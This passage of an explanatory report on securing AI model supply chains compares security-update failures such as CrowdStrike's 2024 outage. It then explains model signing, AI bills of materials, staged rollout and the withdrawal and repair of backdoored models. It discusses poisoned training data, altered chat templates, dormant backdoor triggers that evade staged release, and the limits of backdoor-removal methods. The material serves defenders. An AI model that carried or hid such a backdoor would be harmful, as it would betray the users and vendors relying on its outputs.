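| McAfee, 2010 | Unknown; guesses up to 300,000 computers | Under five hours | Remove a file that Windows needed | Mostly by hand |
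| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million devices | 78 minutes | Crash Windows from inside the kernel | Often by hand |
| Adobe emails, 2025 | Unknown | About 50 hours | Mark emails as spam and raise alerts | Microsoft repaired its own service |
| Gmail messages, 2025 | Unknown | About a day | Quarantine emails | Microsoft restored the previous model |
| Defender, 2026 | Unknown | Less than a day, or about three days | Delete trusted certificates | Mostly by automatic update |

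CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update the fastest, after 78 minutes, but that update caused the most known damage. It spread too quickly for the withdrawal to prevent this, and withdrawing the file could not restart computers that had already crashed. The Adobe error lasted nearly 40 times as long but did much less harm, because the filter could interfere only with emails.

How easily an error can be reversed may matter even more than how many computers it reaches. Defender's error could have affected far more computers than McAfee's, because nearly every Windows computer had the two certificates. But most of these computers still started and could still receive updates, so Microsoft corrected the error through the same channel that had delivered it. McAfee's and CrowdStrike's errors left many computers unable to receive the repair.

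Speed is harder to judge because it also has benefits. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT World Canada that antivirus companies had sped up their updates to keep pace with new malware. Many customers had also stopped testing updates themselves because new ones came too often. A slower release would have spared some of McAfee's customers in April 2010, but on other days it would have left them open to new viruses for longer. The case for speed is weaker for most models, because a vendor that replaces a parcel classifier with a slightly better one is rarely responding to a new attack.

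These cases also show a weakness in the false positive rates that scanner makers publish, which count every file equally even though wrongly flagging one file can do more harm than wrongly flagging thousands of others. If a Windows XP computer held 100,000 files and VirusScan wrongly flagged only `svchost.exe`, its false positive rate on that computer would be 0.001%. That would be an excellent test score, but the computer would not start. After the incident, McAfee planned to check new detections against a list of critical system files, according to CRN.

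A company that uses a model scanner can similarly run each new version on the models its products depend on before letting that version block anything. If the company uses YOLO11, that would be an obvious model to include because three scanners have wrongly reported it as unsafe.

The company should also limit what the scanner can do. Suppose a scanner on the 100,000 handheld devices in the parcel example wrongly flagged the parcel model. If it deleted the file, every courier would lose the app's labels until the vendor sent the model again. If it quarantined the file and kept the previous approved version available, the couriers could keep working while someone investigated. The devices would still need a way to receive corrections without relying on the model or the scanner.

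## Signing, staged release and withdrawal

If a vendor's checks wrongly pass one component in 100, the vendor has about a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 approvals. It therefore needs a response plan before a wrong approval happens. To carry out that plan, the vendor must know exactly which files it shipped and who made them, and it signs files to establish both.

### How to sign and verify a model

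Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works as follows:

1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key. The list and signature go in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
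3. The user downloads everything, calculates the hashes again and compares them with the list.
4. The user checks the signature on the list and confirms that it belongs to the expected publisher.
5. The user loads the model only if both checks succeed.

One signature is enough for the whole model. Changing any file changes its hash, and changing the list to match would invalidate the signature.

The publisher's identity in step 4 is easy to overlook. Anyone can create a key and sign a tampered model with it, and the signature will be valid. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells users of its Granite models to confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM email address.

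Publishers can sign models with their own keys or use a signing service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, a certificate ties the signature to the signer's identity and a public log records the signature, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. A publisher that watches the log could notice signatures that somebody else made in its name.

### Adoption in 2026

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models when their authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's model hub.

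Fewer users check the signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that checks signatures before a program starts, but only for programs that an administrator has marked.

Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on servers. The project's community was still reviewing the proposal in July. In a test with 140 gigabytes of data, calculating the hash needed for the check during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time. Calculating it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read everything from the disk again.

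In the proposal's strict mode, the model does not start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. The same attacker can still stop the service by deleting it, which Kliukovkin considers an acceptable trade-off. The vendor of the invented parcel app could avoid most of this disruption by letting its scanners keep the last verified model whenever a new one fails the check.

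### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the model's files and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not show that the model is safe.

| Attack or mistake | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody replaces the weights on the download server | Yes |
| Somebody edits the chat template after signing | Only if the signature covers the template |
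| The publisher unknowingly trains on poisoned data | No |
| A thief signs a harmful model with the publisher's key | No |
| An attacker supplies an old signed version with a known fault | Only if the user also requires a particular version |
| A middleman backdoors a compressed copy and signs it | No, because the middleman's signature is genuine |

The OpenSSF format can cover a whole release, including chat templates, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign everything. They tend to treat templates and configuration files as code they may need to change later. A user who checks only the weights would miss an altered template like those in the GGUF attacks of November.

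Compressed models are a harder problem, because many people run a copy compressed by someone other than the original developer, and the developer's signature does not cover that copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. None recorded enough information to do this. The original weights and other input data were available for up to 148 of them, but the GGUF format has no field for the software environment in which the publisher compressed the model.

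Published descriptions may lack only a few of the details needed to reproduce a model file. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that documented their work unusually well. They reproduced one file using the published descriptions alone, and seven when they added the number format of each block of weights and a compiler setting that affects rounding. Using the setting that gave matching results on both types of processor they tried did not measurably change the compressed model's quality.

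If the rebuilt file matches the middleman's, the middleman compressed the model honestly. This check would miss a backdoor designed into the original weights to activate when the model is compressed, because the rebuilt file would contain it too. A vendor can at least remove the middleman by compressing the signed original, recording the settings and signing the result.

CoSAI, an industry coalition that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends going beyond simple signatures. At the second of its maturity levels, linked signatures record which model each model was derived from. At the third, signed statements about a model let software check it against a company's rules. These records would make tracing easier, but a dishonest middleman could still sign a false record.

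### What a model's bill of materials should list

After an alarm, the vendor needs to know where a model came from and what else might share its fault. A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, lists the components of a program. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum list for AI systems, covering models, datasets, infrastructure and security measures, among other things.

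It adds to the general list for all software. The latest version of that list is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says this version adds each component's hash and licence, and a signature from whoever wrote the SBOM.

For the parcel model, the most useful entries might look like this:

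| What to list | Invented entry | What it helps the vendor find |
|---|---|---|
| Producer, name and version | The publisher's name, Parcel Classifier 2.1 | The official release, for comparison |
| Hash and hash algorithm | A SHA-256 hash of each file | Exact copies |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from a named public image model | Related models that may share the fault |
| Source and hash of each dataset | 60,000 photographs from two courier firms, labelled by a contractor | Other models trained on the same data |
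| Software needed to run the model | Name and version of the loading library | Devices with a vulnerable library |
| Known vulnerabilities | Link to the publisher's security notices | New warnings about the model |

The G7 guidance gives a hash of the weights as an example of a suitable entry. A vendor should also include hashes of the configuration, custom code and chat template, since attackers have used all three.

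If the list's author cannot obtain a file to hash, the guidance says to mark the hash as unknown. Doing the same for the training data would be sensible, because buyers could then see what is missing instead of assuming the record is complete.

The working group considered a separate entry for a system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do, but decided against it. A vendor that ships an agent should still record the agent's level of autonomy, including which commands it can run and which accounts it can use.

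A bill of materials is mainly useful after somebody has found a backdoor, because it cannot reveal one that its author does not know about. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects such lists to shorten the response to security breaches. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a list is not enough by itself and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices.

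### Releasing to 10,000 devices first

Suppose a vendor has 10 million devices and sends a new model to 10,000 of them, chosen at random. If a fault appears on a share q of devices, the chance that it appears on at least one of the first n is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a staged release starts with 10,000 devices, a fault that appears on one device in 1,000 would produce about 10 reports, and the chance of no reports is about 1 in 22,000. But a trigger that would reach one device in 10 million has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing among those first 10,000.

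| Share of devices affected | Chance of appearing among 10,000 | Among 100,000 | Among 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These figures assume that every affected device sends a report and that the vendor recognises it. If the app normally crashes on 50 of 10,000 devices a day, that number varies by about seven from day to day by chance, so 10 extra crashes could easily go unnoticed. Among 100,000 devices, the same fault would add 100 crashes to the usual 500, which varies by only about 22. The vendor can also compare devices that have the new model with similar ones that still have the old one.

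The first devices to receive an update should resemble the rest. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that Microsoft wants updates to go out in stages partly to avoid false assumptions about location and hardware. If the first 10,000 parcel scanners to be updated were all the same type, a fault that affected only another type would go unnoticed at that stage.

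Even 0.1% is optimistic for a dormant backdoor, because the trigger could appear without anyone noticing. The attacker can also wait until the release is complete before using the backdoor.

In the 2017 CCleaner attack, the attackers sent a second program to only 40 chosen PCs out of about 1.6 million. A random group of 10,000 of those 1.6 million PCs would have had about a 22% chance of including at least one of the 40.

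Staged release catches ordinary faults but not dormant backdoors. It can also limit the damage from a malicious model file that acts immediately, such as one that starts a cryptocurrency miner, provided the vendor monitors processor use and network connections as well as crashes.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed after 2024

Before its faulty update of July 2024, CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages. According to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, CrowdStrike staff received each version first, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty file was a rule update, which did not go through these stages. TechTarget reports that CrowdStrike had been sending 10 to 12 such updates a day to all customers at once.

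CrowdStrike now releases rule updates to gradually larger groups and can withdraw an update if problems appear, its vice president Adam Meyers told a US congressional subcommittee, according to SecurityWeek. If the company had sent the July file to 10,000 computers first, the crashes would probably have been obvious within minutes, and only about 0.1% of the number of computers that actually crashed would have done so.

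CrowdStrike also fixed the flaw that let a bad rule crash Windows. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says that on 25 July the company added a check to stop the program from reading past the end of its list of inputs. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. Customers gained more control over updates, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*.

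Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, monitor the results and test their incident response plans, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025). The company also planned a private preview in July 2025 of a way to run security products outside the kernel. It has also added Quick Machine Recovery, which remotely repairs computers that cannot start.

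A vendor of AI products could easily repeat CrowdStrike's original mistake. If it releases its app in stages but the app downloads the latest model directly, a bad model can still reach every device at once, so model updates need a staged release of their own.

### Withdrawing a bad model

Once a vendor has good reason to think that a model is harmful, it should act in this order:

1. **Stop distribution.** The vendor removes the model from its download servers, blocks its hash and pauses any automatic process that might fetch or rebuild it. It keeps an isolated copy for investigators.
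2. **Find derived copies.** A search by hash misses compressed and fine-tuned copies, so the vendor also needs the bill of materials and build records.
3. **Return to a known version.** Devices go back to an earlier approved model that does not share the fault.
4. **Replace stolen credentials.** The vendor cancels every password and access key that the harmful component could have read, issues new ones and confirms that the old ones no longer work.
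5. **Notify users.** They need the affected version numbers, hashes and dates, a description of what the model may have done, and instructions.

Some of these steps can overlap. If a malicious file has run on a server, replacing credentials is too urgent to wait until the vendor has found every copy. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker was testing stolen credentials within hours.

Returning to an earlier version may not remove a backdoor that came from the base model, because every earlier version built on that base may contain it too. A signature check that rejects old versions, to stop attackers from reinstalling them, may also block the vendor's own rollback. The vendor can avoid this by re-signing the old weights as a new release with a higher version number.

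A company that releases a model should test the whole withdrawal process before it has to use it. After its failure, CrowdStrike promised to test rollbacks as well as updates, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

Replacing the model does not undo what it has already done. If its files ran harmful code, the vendor may have to rebuild the affected machines, because the code could have installed other software. If a backdoor changed the model's answers, users may need to review past decisions. The courier firms, for example, would have to review damage claims they rejected because the model labelled the parcel "intact".

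### Why replacement is safer than repair

When no earlier version is clean, removing the backdoor may look cheaper than training a new model. Reese and colleagues describe several ways to try this. One is fine-tuning the model on clean data that somebody has checked. Another is pruning, which deletes parts of the network that seem to respond to the trigger. Some methods combine pruning with fine-tuning. A third is distillation, in which a teacher model guides the retraining of the suspect model.

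Reese and colleagues consider two newer methods that change the model more drastically to be promising. SEAM trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then reteaches the task with a small set of correct examples. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the rest.

The TrojAI programme tested some defences on image classifiers. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked afterwards and how accurate the models were on ordinary pictures:

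| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the model's activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning did the most damage to models that had no backdoor. A vendor that prunes a model because of a false alarm could therefore turn a good model into a poor one.

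Correcting activations worked much better, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights. A second network adjusts the model's internal calculations while the model runs. The researchers trained that network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and gave it 300 clean reference pictures. Few vendors have a comparable collection for their own model. In a related test, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% when the reference pictures came from a different kind of data.

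TrojAI combined the two goals of a repair, disabling the backdoor and preserving accuracy, in a score called *fidelity*:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × ACC_after / ACC_before,

where ASR is the attack success rate and ACC is the accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a repair cut the parcel model's attack success rate from 98% to 7% and its accuracy from 96% to 92%. Its fidelity would be about 0.89, which sounds good. But 70 of every 1,000 damaged parcels with a green dot would still pass as intact.

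The vendor could calculate this score only if it knew the trigger, and a model may contain a second backdoor that nobody has found. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot guarantee complete removal.

A replacement from an unrelated, trusted source avoids the original backdoor, but it needs the same checks as any other new model. If the vendor has to keep the old model running in the meantime, Reese and colleagues suggest combining a quick filter that rejects suspicious inputs with slower correction of the model. The vendor should also limit what the model can do, for example by having a person confirm every "intact" label before a courier firm rejects a claim.
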